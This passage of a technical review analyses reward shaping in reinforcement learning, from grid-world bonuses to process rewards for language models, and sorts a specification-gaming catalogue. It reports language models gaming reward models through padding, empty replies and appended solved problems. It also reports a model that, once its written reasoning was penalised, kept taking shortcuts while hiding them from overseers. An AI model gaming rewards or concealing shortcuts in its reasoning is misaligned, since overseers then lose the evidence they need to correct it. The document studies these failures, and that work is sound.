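Shaping helped greatly in DoorKey, where an agent that explores at random rarely completes all three stages. Agents without shaping had the highest average in LavaGap, where the agent crosses a gap in a strip of lava, and in FourRooms, where it only has to find a goal. The drops were large relative to the variation between runs for the model's first shaping functions, but not for the revised ones. The averages don't show why shaping hurt. Wang and colleagues don't trace the losses in these two tasks to loops, and poor shaping can slow learning without changing the best policy.

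To decide what the model should fix, they used a simple exploitation detector that raised an alarm if the average shaped reward in a trial run was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. A circling agent sets off this alarm, but so does an agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door but hasn't yet found the goal. When they switched the detector off in KeyCorridor, another key-and-door task, success rose from 71% to 100%. They concluded that false alarms had been prompting the model to rewrite good functions.

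That evidence is weak. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and in the same experiment success fell from 71% to 18% when a different detector was removed, even though that detector could not have raised an alarm. In another test, a higher threshold, which should mean fewer false alarms, went with lower success in KeyCorridor. The detector's ambiguity is clear from its definition, regardless of how much harm the experiments measured. A designer can avoid it by checking the reward function for rewards that the agent can collect again each time it goes around a loop. A reward of 0.02 per forward step fails this check, while a one-time bonus for the key passes.

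### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus rewards whatever the agent has seldom seen, so unlike an event bonus, it doesn't require the designer to know which events are useful. The reward for the same move changes with what the agent has already done, and the 1999 theorem doesn't directly cover rewards that change this way.

The simplest novelty bonus gives the agent a reward of α/n on its nth visit to a state. Others train a network to predict what the agent will see next and reward the agent for prediction errors. These errors normally shrink as the agent sees the same things again, but they don't shrink when what it sees is random. An agent with such a bonus can get stuck watching a television that changes channels at random, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Because the bonus never fades, it works like a proximity term, rewarding the agent for staying near the television.

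A novelty bonus can encourage detours even if it shrinks with repeated visits. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained agents on DoorKey-8×8 with a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a cell, restarting the count each episode. An agent about to collect the goal reward of 1 loses 1 − γ in discounted return if it delays by one step. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, that loss is 0.005, so even a fourth visit to a cell, worth 0.00625, more than makes up for it. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the agent loses 0.01 per step of delay and earns only 0.005 for a first visit, so detours rarely increase its return.

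The trained agents behaved accordingly. After training, they took 37.3 steps per episode with the small bonus, against 35.9 for agents without a bonus, and 62.0 with the large bonus. A corrected version of the large bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged, reduced this to 51.2. Agents with no bonus never learned the task at the higher gamma, so the large bonus was necessary even though it distracted the agents. Forbes and colleagues report the variation among 16 parallel copies of the environment, which is weak evidence of how much results would vary if the whole training were repeated.

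The size of the bonus can also determine whether an agent learns. Wang and colleagues tested random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching states where one network fails to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network. On the smaller DoorKey-5×5, agents without shaping succeeded in 99.8% of episodes. Adding RND with a bonus weight of 0.1 cut the success rate to 13.2%, while a bonus weight of 0.01 raised it to 100%.

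### Potentials that change during training

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. If Φₜ is the potential at step t, the safe term is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The sum still cancels as long as the program subtracts, when the agent leaves a state, the same potential it added when the agent arrived. For example, if a cell's potential is 3 when the agent arrives and training then raises it to 5, the program must still subtract 3 when the agent leaves. If it subtracts 5, the agent loses 2 for passing through. The potentials must also stay bounded, and the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action.

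Bahrpeyma points out that this condition is easy to break in learners that store old moves and train on them again. If the program recomputes the arrival part of a stored reward with a newer potential but leaves the departure part unchanged, the rewards no longer cancel. Recomputing both parts with the current potential restores the ordinary fixed form, but the learner's problem then changes slightly with each revision of the potential.

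Harutyunyan and colleagues converted the advice on their 20-by-20 grid into a supposedly safe reward term by using a changing potential. This potential, Φ(s, a), depends on both the state and the action, and their method learns it from the negated advice.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in their guarantee of policy invariance, and Harutyunyan was one of the co-authors. With the shaping term, the learner's Q-values become

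Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

Unlike an ordinary potential, Φₜ shifts the values of the actions in a state by different amounts, so the agent has to add it back before comparing them. Harutyunyan and colleagues had added back only the initial potential, Φ₀, which they set to zero. That is correct only for the first action of a run.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and deliberately bad advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from it. Even with a gamma of only 0.3, an agent next to the goal could earn about 1.10 by stepping away and back forever, compared with 1 for entering the goal. Agents using the original method did not learn the best policy, even with extra exploration, but agents that added back the current potential did.

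When the advice was good, corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. During learning, the latest Φₜ is more negative than the values used in earlier rewards, so adding it back penalises the recommended actions. Once Φ has settled, the correction exactly removes the long-run value of the advice, so the advice no longer guides the agent.

Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the reward unchanged and adding the learned advice only when the agent chooses an action, with a weight that falls to zero during training. With this method, called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent recovered from the bad advice and learned faster with good advice. The results somewhat overstate how well PIES works, because the team matched the rate of fading to the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for bad advice on the small grid and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't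 know how good the advice is can't tune the rate this way.

### Taking the novelty bonus back

The corrected bonus that Forbes and colleagues tested on DoorKey lets the agent collect novelty rewards as usual and subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. Because later rewards count for less, the subtraction must be larger than the sum of the bonuses. With a gamma of 0.99, an agent that collects a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 100-step episode must lose about 2.7 on the last. The discounted total of the bonuses and the subtraction is then zero for every policy. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it, which holds for most novelty bonuses.

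The method helps only while the agent hasn't learned to expect the final subtraction. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the long delay as an advantage, since the bonus can guide exploration before the agent learns that it will be subtracted. The large subtraction at the end can also teach the agent to avoid the states it occupies late in an episode, including those near the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore made a second version that subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the final correction averages about zero.

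On DoorKey with the large bonus, agents with the adjusted correction learned the task in 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for agents with the plain bonus. Agents with the unadjusted correction never learned it. With the smallest bonus, which hardly changed the best policy, agents with the plain bonus learned slightly faster, in 1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million for the adjusted correction. In a small cliff-walking task, agents with RND or the unadjusted correction failed to reach the goal, while agents with the adjusted correction did as well as agents with no bonus. On a longer cliff, none of the methods produced a reliable policy.

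The method has a more serious weakness in long episodes. With a gamma of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires subtracting about 23,000 at the end. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested two versions of the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long episodes. Neither version scored a point, although they ran each only once.

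A generalisation of this method takes back each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end. Shorter delays worked better, and a single step worked best. With a one-step delay, the agent receives a bonus and loses slightly more on the next move, much as it does with the potential placed only at a subgoal. This version scored significantly lower than plain RND. PIES did well at first, then declined sharply as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. In this game, the agent apparently still needed the bonus after PIES had removed it.

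Their new method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would reverse a preference between actions. The learner uses the base reward alone to estimate whether each action is worse than following its current policy. If so, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough that the action also looks worse under the combined reward. If not, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the action still looks at least as good. Like the harmless progress term of 0.2 in the corridor, such a bonus doesn't have to be potential-based.

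All versions of ADOPS averaged a higher score than plain RND. Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage (p = 0.038) for a version that introduces the correction gradually, which they ran 20 times. They added the gradual start because the agent's value estimates are poor early in training. The guarantee depends on those estimates, which contain almost no information about which actions are good until the agent has found some reward. The evidence for ADOPS comes from a single game and a single kind of novelty bonus.

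### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking novelty rewards back at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They model the agent's problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed since training began. An action then both moves the agent and changes what it knows. A rule for choosing actions in this larger problem is a learning algorithm, since it specifies how the agent should act after each possible history.

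The value of a state in this problem has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing, and the value of information is how much its observations add to that. Being close to a known goal has a high value of opportunity. Exploring an empty corner of a maze has value of information because the agent then knows to search elsewhere. Watching the noisy television produces large prediction errors but no information that helps with the task, so a bonus for prediction error overvalues it.

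A designer can now define a potential φ over histories and add γφ(new history) − φ(old history) to the reward. Lidayan and colleagues proved that terms of this form, and only these, are guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged. They tested this in a setting where one program trains another to learn. The inner program had ten pulls to divide between two slot machines, which paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and it was not told which was which. When it received a bonus for each pull of whichever machine had paid out first, it learned to stick with that machine too persistently. When the number of such pulls was used as a potential instead, it learned the best strategy, and did so sooner than without shaping.

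For ordinary training, where the result is a fixed policy, the guarantee also requires that the potential never fall during training and that it have an upper limit. The number of different states the agent has ever visited meets both conditions if the environment has finitely many states. Such a potential must eventually almost stop growing, and after that it can't noticeably favor one policy over another for making discoveries. The bonus fades because there is little left to learn, so the designer doesn't have to choose a schedule for reducing it.

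In one test, an agent could pull 100 levers, one of which paid 10, and the potential was the number of levers it had tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. If it tries all 100, the shaping term subtracts 10 from the reward for every later pull, given the test's gamma of 0.9. This is harmless because the task never ends. In a task that can end early, such a constant would act as a time penalty.

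They also used Mountain Car, where a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The table shows the results for three reward terms based on the car's distance from the bottom, with ten training runs each.

| Added term | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward for the current distance | Climbed higher early in training, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting |
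| Current distance as a potential | Kept the right goal but didn't speed up learning |
| Greatest distance so far in training, smoothed, as a potential | Learned to reach the goal sooner |

The first term is a proximity term, and the agent exploited it. The second penalizes the car every time it rolls back, which it has to do to gain speed. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is why the term didn't help. The third rewards new records and adds no penalty for rolling back.

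Prediction error doesn't meet their conditions, because it can rise and fall. They propose splitting the bonus in two to handle the noisy television. The first part is an ordinary potential equal to the prediction error of a model that stays fixed within each episode, so the agent gains by going to an unfamiliar place but not by staying there. The second is a potential over histories equal to the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of examples. Random channels can't improve that accuracy indefinitely, so the agent has no lasting reason to watch.

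## Step-by-step rewards for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a program can check the final answer, as with many maths and coding problems, the task can be described in the same terms as the corridor. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and an action as the next token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The base reward, which arrives only at the end, is typically 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and nearly everyone sets gamma to 1.

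A solution can run to thousands of tokens before the model receives that single reward, so some designers add process rewards. They train a second network, called a process reward model, to score each step. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish scores that estimate the chance of the solution ending in the right answer from scores that judge whether the step itself is correct. They find that process reward models are often useful for choosing among finished answers, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear because the language model being trained may exploit them severely.

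A language model's state is the text so far, so it can't return to an earlier state the way a robot can walk back to an earlier cell. If it repeats a sentence, the new state is the text with that sentence in it twice. Since there are no loops and only one path leads to any given text, no reward term can fail the loop test or the path test. With gamma at 1, any process reward is a difference of potentials if the potential of a text is the sum of the rewards collected in reaching it.

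Only the theorem's condition on endings still applies here. A process reward is safe for every base reward only if its total is the same for every finished answer to the same prompt. If the total is 0.3 higher for one answer than for another, the process reward overrides any base reward that favours the second by less than 0.3. A designer can therefore check a process reward by working out its total for whole answers, without examining individual steps.

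### Scores that add up

Suppose each step earns a score between 0 and 1 and training adds up the scores. An answer with n steps that average 0.9 earns 0.9n, so the score works like an alive bonus, and the model decides when the episode ends. If a correct result earns 5, six needless steps at 0.9 each add 5.4, more than the reward for a correct result.

Even with a perfect scorer, a model could gain reward by adding needless steps. If the score represents the chance of reaching the right answer, a needless step leaves that chance unchanged, so it receives the same high score again. Such a score is a proximity term, which rewards the model for being close to a solution rather than for getting closer.

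Gao, Xu and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on competition maths problems. To label the data for the process reward model, they had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any completion reached the right answer.

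During training, the solutions grew longer and had more steps. Many of the new steps were short and contributed nothing, and eventually some consisted of a single word or an emoji. In one example, the task is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The opening steps score between 0.93 and 0.98, later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" still score between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole answer scores 146.42. With the weights Gao and colleagues used, a correct result adds 5, about 3% of that score.

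Their training also penalized the model for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, which is a common safeguard. For a step that the trained model writes with near certainty, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the original model gave that step. A score of 0.9 for a needless step therefore exceeds the penalty unless the original model gave that step a probability below about 1 in 8,000.

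### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Clip picks a threshold η and replaces each step's score with

min(score − η, 0),

so a good step earns nothing and a poor one loses reward. Delta replaces the score of each step with that score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing, since the base reward already judges the result.

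The table uses the example of a four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Its last row is a true potential-based term, included for comparison. The potential is minus the score of the latest step, except at the bare prompt and the finished answer, where it is zero.

| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
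| Clip, η = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Potential-based | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Delta gives the same differences as the potential-based term, but one step earlier, and it omits the initial −0.9. Its total is therefore the score of the first step. Delta is bounded but not potential-based, because a model can gain up to 1 by opening with a sentence that the scorer rates highly. This gain is small compared with the reward of 5 for a correct result, and padding the solution does not increase it.

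Giving the reward earlier also changes what the model learns. Training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Under the potential-based term, this sum depends only on the previous step's score, which the current step can no longer affect. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta it is the current step's score. Delta therefore trains each step to score well by itself, whereas the raw sum also credits a step with the scores of the steps after it.

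A model that could finish now still gets more credit for writing another high-scoring step first, because the last step gets no score. Clipping the scores before taking differences removes this incentive, because every step before the last then gets zero or negative credit.

The table shows percent accuracy on the MATH test set. "Greedy" means the model always chooses its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random from its own probabilities.

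| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct result only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With raw step scores | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The figures for raw scores come from the first of five passes through the training data because the model deteriorated further after that. Clip and Delta clearly prevented the damage, but it is less clear that the corrected scores helped. Adding them to the reward for a correct result changed greedy accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 points across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, with one score for each model.

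Gao and colleagues also padded a correct solution with repetition and checked how various formulas scored it. Some padded versions still outscored the original when the formula deducted a penalty for length. Dividing the total score by the number of steps also failed to prevent this when the padding repeated the final sentence often enough. An average doesn't grow with length alone, but it rises whenever the added steps score above it.

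### Taking the lowest score

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so an answer is worth only as much as its worst step. Because these scores can be negative, a model rewarded with their sum gains by writing more of the steps that score well and avoiding those that might score badly.

In one example from the training runs, the model has to rotate a complex number. It writes three steps of general thinking, then six steps of calculation that contain mistakes. The thinking steps score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The calculation steps score 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The whole answer totals 2.54, but the thinking steps alone total 2.71, so the model would have received more reward by stopping before the calculation.

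When step scores were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, whether or not it also included rewards for correct results. Models learned to produce reasoning about problems without solving them. By training step 80, their average over five maths benchmarks was around 30%, below the original model's 39.5%. When the minimum step score was used instead of the sum, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps. Models trained on step scores alone reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for models trained only on rewards for correct results.

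The minimum also favours stopping early in the rotation example, since the worst thinking step scores 0.75 and the worst calculation step scores −0.70. The sum gives the three thinking steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so the model learns to write more steps like them. The minimum instead gives −0.70 to every step up to the worst one, so the thinking steps become less likely along with the mistakes. Under the minimum, the model would have to produce a shortened answer by chance before it could learn that shortening increases the reward.

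Because the formula uses the lowest step score, adding a step can reduce the reward but never raise it. This favours short answers, much as a time penalty does. In every run on step scores alone, the models eventually began to exploit the scores again, in one case at around training step 270. They replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high scores to the scorer, which judges each step without access to later ones and so can't detect that the pleasantry is the whole answer. Given that high score, the formula left the model nothing to gain by continuing.

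They found a third kind of exploitation in experiments with baselines. A baseline is an average that training subtracts from the reward, so that the model learns from how each answer compares with other answers to the same problem. One version subtracted b, the average step reward of the other answers, from the reward at every step. An answer with n steps then loses nb, which makes the baseline a time penalty whenever b is positive. The models learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

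Subtracting a baseline from each answer's total reward would have been harmless, because every answer would lose the same amount. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by measuring the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length instead of by the number of steps.

To stop the empty replies, they gave the model checked answers for 800 of its 8,000 training problems. This mixture was stable and had the best average, 53.3%. Nearly all of its lead over training on checked results alone came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On a second model, the lead was smaller but spread more evenly across benchmarks.

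With the weight of the step scores doubled, the mixture collapsed too. At step 361, the program that checks final results began to accept some long, repetitive answers as correct, and accuracy dropped sharply within five updates. The model was exploiting a flaw in that program that no correction to the step scores could fix.

### Averages and step counts

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried several ways of combining step scores and saw models change the number of steps in both directions. Their process reward model marks each step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole answer. One formula combines the two:

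0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Splitting a sound step into several small ones does nothing for an answer that is correct throughout, because its ratio is already 1. For an answer with mistakes, splitting the correct steps makes the mistakes a smaller share of the total. With two faulty steps out of 19, the ratio is 0.895, and with two out of 39 it is 0.949. The formula therefore favours more steps, although the gain here is only about 0.02.

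The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can magnify that gain. GRPO generates several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the ratio, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into a strong signal. The models did inflate their solutions. The solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at step 270, with simple additions spread over several steps. This reward formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

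A second formula gives each correct step a reward of 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the answer. It then subtracts the mean of these rewards over all steps in all answers and divides by their standard deviation. Without a penalty on the step count, models trained this way packed each solution into one step.

A single correct step earns 1, and ten correct steps at 1/10 each also add up to 1, so the dilution that Rahman and colleagues describe does not by itself favour single-step answers. The difference comes from subtracting the average reward per step, as it did for Cheng and colleagues. Suppose 15 answers have ten correct steps each and one answer has a single correct step. The average over all 151 steps is about 0.106. Subtracting it from every step leaves each ten-step answer with a total of −0.06 and the one-step answer with 0.89. If most steps were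 wrong, the average would be negative, and the same formula would favour more steps.

The third method, Selective Advantage, rewards only the steps marked correct when an answer does better than its group, and penalizes only the steps marked incorrect when it does worse. A trivial step marked correct can therefore be rewarded but never penalized, so padding can only become more likely. The number of steps rose throughout training. Rahman and colleagues point to another cause, that the scorer missed mistakes in long solutions, which would have strengthened the effect.

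The table compares the direction that follows from each formula with what the models did.

| Formula | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of positive scores | More steps | Needless steps, words and emoji |
| Sum of positive and negative scores | More easy steps, fewer risky ones | Thinking without solving |
| Lowest score | Fewer steps | Pleasantries or empty answers |
| Average subtracted at each step | Fewer steps if the average is positive | One long step |
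| Share of correct steps | More steps in flawed answers | 19 steps became 39 |
| ±1/K, average subtracted at each step | Fewer steps if the average is positive | One step |
| Credit without blame for correct steps | More steps | Steadily more steps |

The predicted direction matches the observed one in all seven cases. Predicting a direction is easier once the result is known, but each prediction takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The theorem shows only that the rewards in all seven cases could change which answers are best, and the arithmetic is needed to find the direction of the change. Neither predicts when a model will start exploiting a reward. For example, the sum caused a collapse within 25 steps, while the minimum took more than ten times as long to cause one.

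### Potentials for text

A designer who wants step-by-step guidance without these side effects can use a potential that returns to zero when the answer ends. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose one based on how much text is still to come. They train a network to predict, after each token,

−(1 − γˡ),

where l is the number of tokens left. This value is what the model would collect from a penalty of 1 − γ on every remaining token. With a gamma of 0.999, it is about −0.63 when 1,000 tokens remain and −0.10 when 100 remain.

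Zhang and colleagues distinguish two uses of the prediction. Adding the penalty itself to the reward changes the task, because the model must then trade accuracy against length. Using the prediction as a potential, set to zero at the end marker, leaves the task unchanged. A token that shortens the expected remainder from 1,000 tokens to 100 earns about 0.54, and one that lengthens it from 100 to 1,000 loses about as much. If the prediction at the prompt is −0.63, the discounted sum of these rewards is 0.63 for every answer, regardless of length.

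This requires the same gamma in the shaping term and in the return. Most language model training uses a gamma of 1, so a designer who used 0.999 only in the shaping term would add a small reward for each extra token, encouraging the model to write more.

Zhang and colleagues recommend first training the network that supplies the potential, then freezing it. The network predicts how long the current model will keep writing, so its predictions become outdated as the model changes. But if the designer keeps updating the network while the model trains, the shaping rewards also change, and the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly".

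The theorem's extension to changing potentials suggests that freezing the network is sufficient but not always necessary. If the program scores each finished answer with a single version of the network, the rewards still cancel, and every answer to the same prompt gets the same total. Problems can arise if the program scores one answer with two versions, or if the learner's value estimates lag behind changes to the network. Zhang and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning with this term, so nobody knows yet whether it speeds up training.

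A potential could have no effect with some training methods. Standard GRPO gives each answer a single reward and subtracts the group's average, which cancels any term with the same total for every answer. A potential can only help a method that assigns credit to individual steps or tokens.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward term to encourage a model to try different approaches. It defines the potential of a text as how much the text differs from the model's other answers to the same problem, and it cites the 1999 theorem to state that the term leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But the theorem's proof requires the potential to be zero at the end, and the paper doesn't reset it, so each answer keeps γᵀ times its final diversity, where T is its length. The term therefore amounts to a bonus for unusual answers, and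 it affects GRPO only because the potential isn't reset.

When Hu and colleagues let every answer earn a bonus for differing from the others, answers became extremely long and accuracy fell, since a long, rambling answer easily differs from the rest. A length penalty kept the answers short, but accuracy was still poor. The bonus worked when they gave it only to correct answers, capped it, and reduced its weight during training. The best version averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for the same training method without the bonus.

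Restricting the bonus to correct answers also limits how much it can distort the task. If a correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of at most B, and a wrong one earns nothing, the policy that earns the most reward has a success rate at least 1/(1 + B) times the highest possible rate. With B at 0.1, that is about 91%. A wrong answer always earns less than a correct one, but the bonus can still favor an unusual method over a slightly more reliable one.

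### Length and format

Long answers are slow and expensive to generate, so designers often make the reward depend directly on length. Yang and colleagues describe several methods. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any answer above a length limit and tightens the limit over successive rounds of training. DAPO applies a penalty that grows as an answer exceeds a threshold. LEASH raises its penalty when answers are longer than the target and lowers it when they are shorter.

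A fixed penalty per token is a time penalty in a task the agent can end at any time. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning lower the reward by 0.1, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. On a problem the model can't solve, the best policy is to stop immediately.

A discount factor below 1 also favours short answers but doesn't reward giving up. With gamma at 0.9999, a correct answer is worth about 0.61 after 5,000 tokens and 0.55 after 6,000, while a wrong answer is worth nothing at any length. Yang and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tried this with language models.

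Zhang and colleagues report that ART, a model trained with a reward for correct results and a length penalty, scored 51.25% on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. The original model scored 60.00%. ART's answers were 15% shorter, averaging 5,599 tokens instead of 6,595. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because ART also had further training that the original model didn't. When Zhang and colleagues used their length predictions to steer the original model to answers of about the same length as ART's, without retraining it, it scored 54.17%. Shorter answers therefore seem to bring some loss of accuracy whatever the method.

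Whether that loss is a fault depends on what the designer wants. If tokens are expensive, the penalty belongs to the base reward, and a model that makes a few more mistakes to save tokens is behaving as intended. If the penalty is there only to discourage rambling, it is an added term and has made the model worse.

Format rewards raise a smaller problem. A designer may give a model a fixed bonus for putting its answer where a program can find it. Like any one-time bonus, this can lower the model's base reward by at most the size of the bonus. Rahman and colleagues avoided even that loss by multiplying the verdict by a format check instead of adding a bonus. Their reward equals the verdict if the response has exactly one marked answer and nothing after it, and zero otherwise, so a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing.

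In their case, the format rule was necessary. Without it, models attempted the problem and then appended a different one that they had already solved. The process reward model gave the appended solution the full reward of 1, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. This was again a faulty judgement of the result, but a simple check on the answer's format prevented it.

### Penalties on written reasoning

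Designers can also penalise what a model writes while it reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall didn't mean it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise its models' written reasoning.

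A model can get more reward by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. Suppose the grading program gives a shortcut 0.9 on average and an honest attempt 0.6, and a penalty of 0.5 applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it then yields 0.4 on average, less than an honest attempt, but taking it without mentioning it still yields 0.9.

| Behaviour | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
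|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The penalty makes taking the shortcut and explaining it the worst choice, but taking it without explanation is still the best. A model that hasn't yet learned to leave out the explanation may switch to honest attempts for a while, so part of an early improvement can be real. To make the honest attempt the best choice, the penalty would have to exceed 0.3 and apply to the shortcut itself, however the model described it. That requires a way to detect shortcuts without relying on the model's account. Fixing the grader to raise the honest attempt's reward relative to the shortcut's would also work.

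The theorem correctly classifies the penalty as unsafe, because answers that mention a shortcut receive a different total reward from answers that don't. But it measures harm only by the base reward, which is 0.9 for both kinds of shortcut, so switching from open to silent shortcuts counts as harmless. The switch removes the evidence overseers would have used to notice the shortcut, and no part of the reward measures that loss.

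The calculation also can't be used to predict how strong a penalty can be before a model stops mentioning its shortcuts. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Baker and others, in which light pressure on written reasoning sometimes improved performance, but heavy penalties led models to write harmless-looking text that concealed what they were doing.

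## How much of the specification-gaming catalogue the theory explains

The failures described so far were found by searching for cases with added reward terms, so they can't show how much of specification gaming the theory explains. Krakovna's catalogue is a broader sample because its contributors looked for any system that satisfied its objective without doing what the designer wanted.

### How the list grew

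Krakovna published the list in April 2018 with 30 examples from earlier collections by Gwern Branwen, Joel Lehman, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Readers sent in more through an online form. Krakovna edits the descriptions and keeps a case only if it is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The copy used here, *Specification Gaming Examples*, was online by April 2024 and has 62 entries. Its newest case dates from 2021, so it may be an older version of the list.

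The list can't show how often shaping fails, because nobody submits shaping terms that did no harm. Publicity also affects what gets submitted. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *specification gaming examples in ai*, one commenter reported a number of new submissions after the list received some attention. Krakovna keeps only clear hacks, so the list leaves out milder damage from shaping, such as a slightly longer route to the goal.

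The list also omits some well-documented shaping failures. It includes the Lego case from Irpan's 2018 essay but not his story of the robot that learned to run out of bounds. It also omits the simulated characters that stood still to collect a survival bonus, which Pardo and colleagues reported in 2017 and Reda and colleagues in 2020. The list therefore probably understates how common exploited shaping terms are.

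About 25 of the 62 entries come from evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly varies the best of many candidates. Such programs usually give each candidate one score for a whole run, so the candidates seldom have step-by-step rewards to exploit.

### Sorting the entries

Krakovna and colleagues name several causes of gaming, including shaping rewards that are not potential-based, badly described outcomes, errors in learned rewards and simulator bugs. They don't count how many entries each cause explains. The count below is this report's own and relies on the catalogue's short descriptions. It puts each entry through these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

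1. Did the system exploit an error in a simulator, a game or a learned model of the world? (Bug)
2. Did a trained model or a person misjudge what the system had done? (Fooled judge)
3. Did the system exploit a term added to a base reward, in the way the theory predicts? (Added term)
4. Did it collect the task's own reward in a loop, or gain by delaying or hastening an ending? (Loop or ending)
5. Did it meet the stated objective while missing what the designer wanted? (Wrong measure)

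| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Added term | 2 |
| Loop or ending | 10 |
| Wrong measure | 18 |
| Bug | 22 |
| Fooled judge | 6 |
| Other | 4 |

The theorem directly covers two of the 62 entries. The same reasoning about loops and endings explains ten more, for a total of just under a fifth. Nearly three quarters of the entries are wrong measures, bugs or fooled judges. The theorem doesn't address these, because it assumes the base reward and the environment are correct and concerns only whether an added term changes the best policy.

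### Loops and endings

The two entries that involve an added term are the bicycle and the soccer robot. The group that involves a loop or an ending includes the boat race, Elevator Action, the Qbert player that keeps earning extra lives, the pancake robot and the paused Tetris game. The remaining five need more explanation.

In a pinball game, a trained network moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers. It then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely without triggering the tilt penalty. The reward consisted only of the game's points, with no added term to exploit. Krakovna and colleagues point out that finding such a loophole is a good sign in research on learning algorithms.

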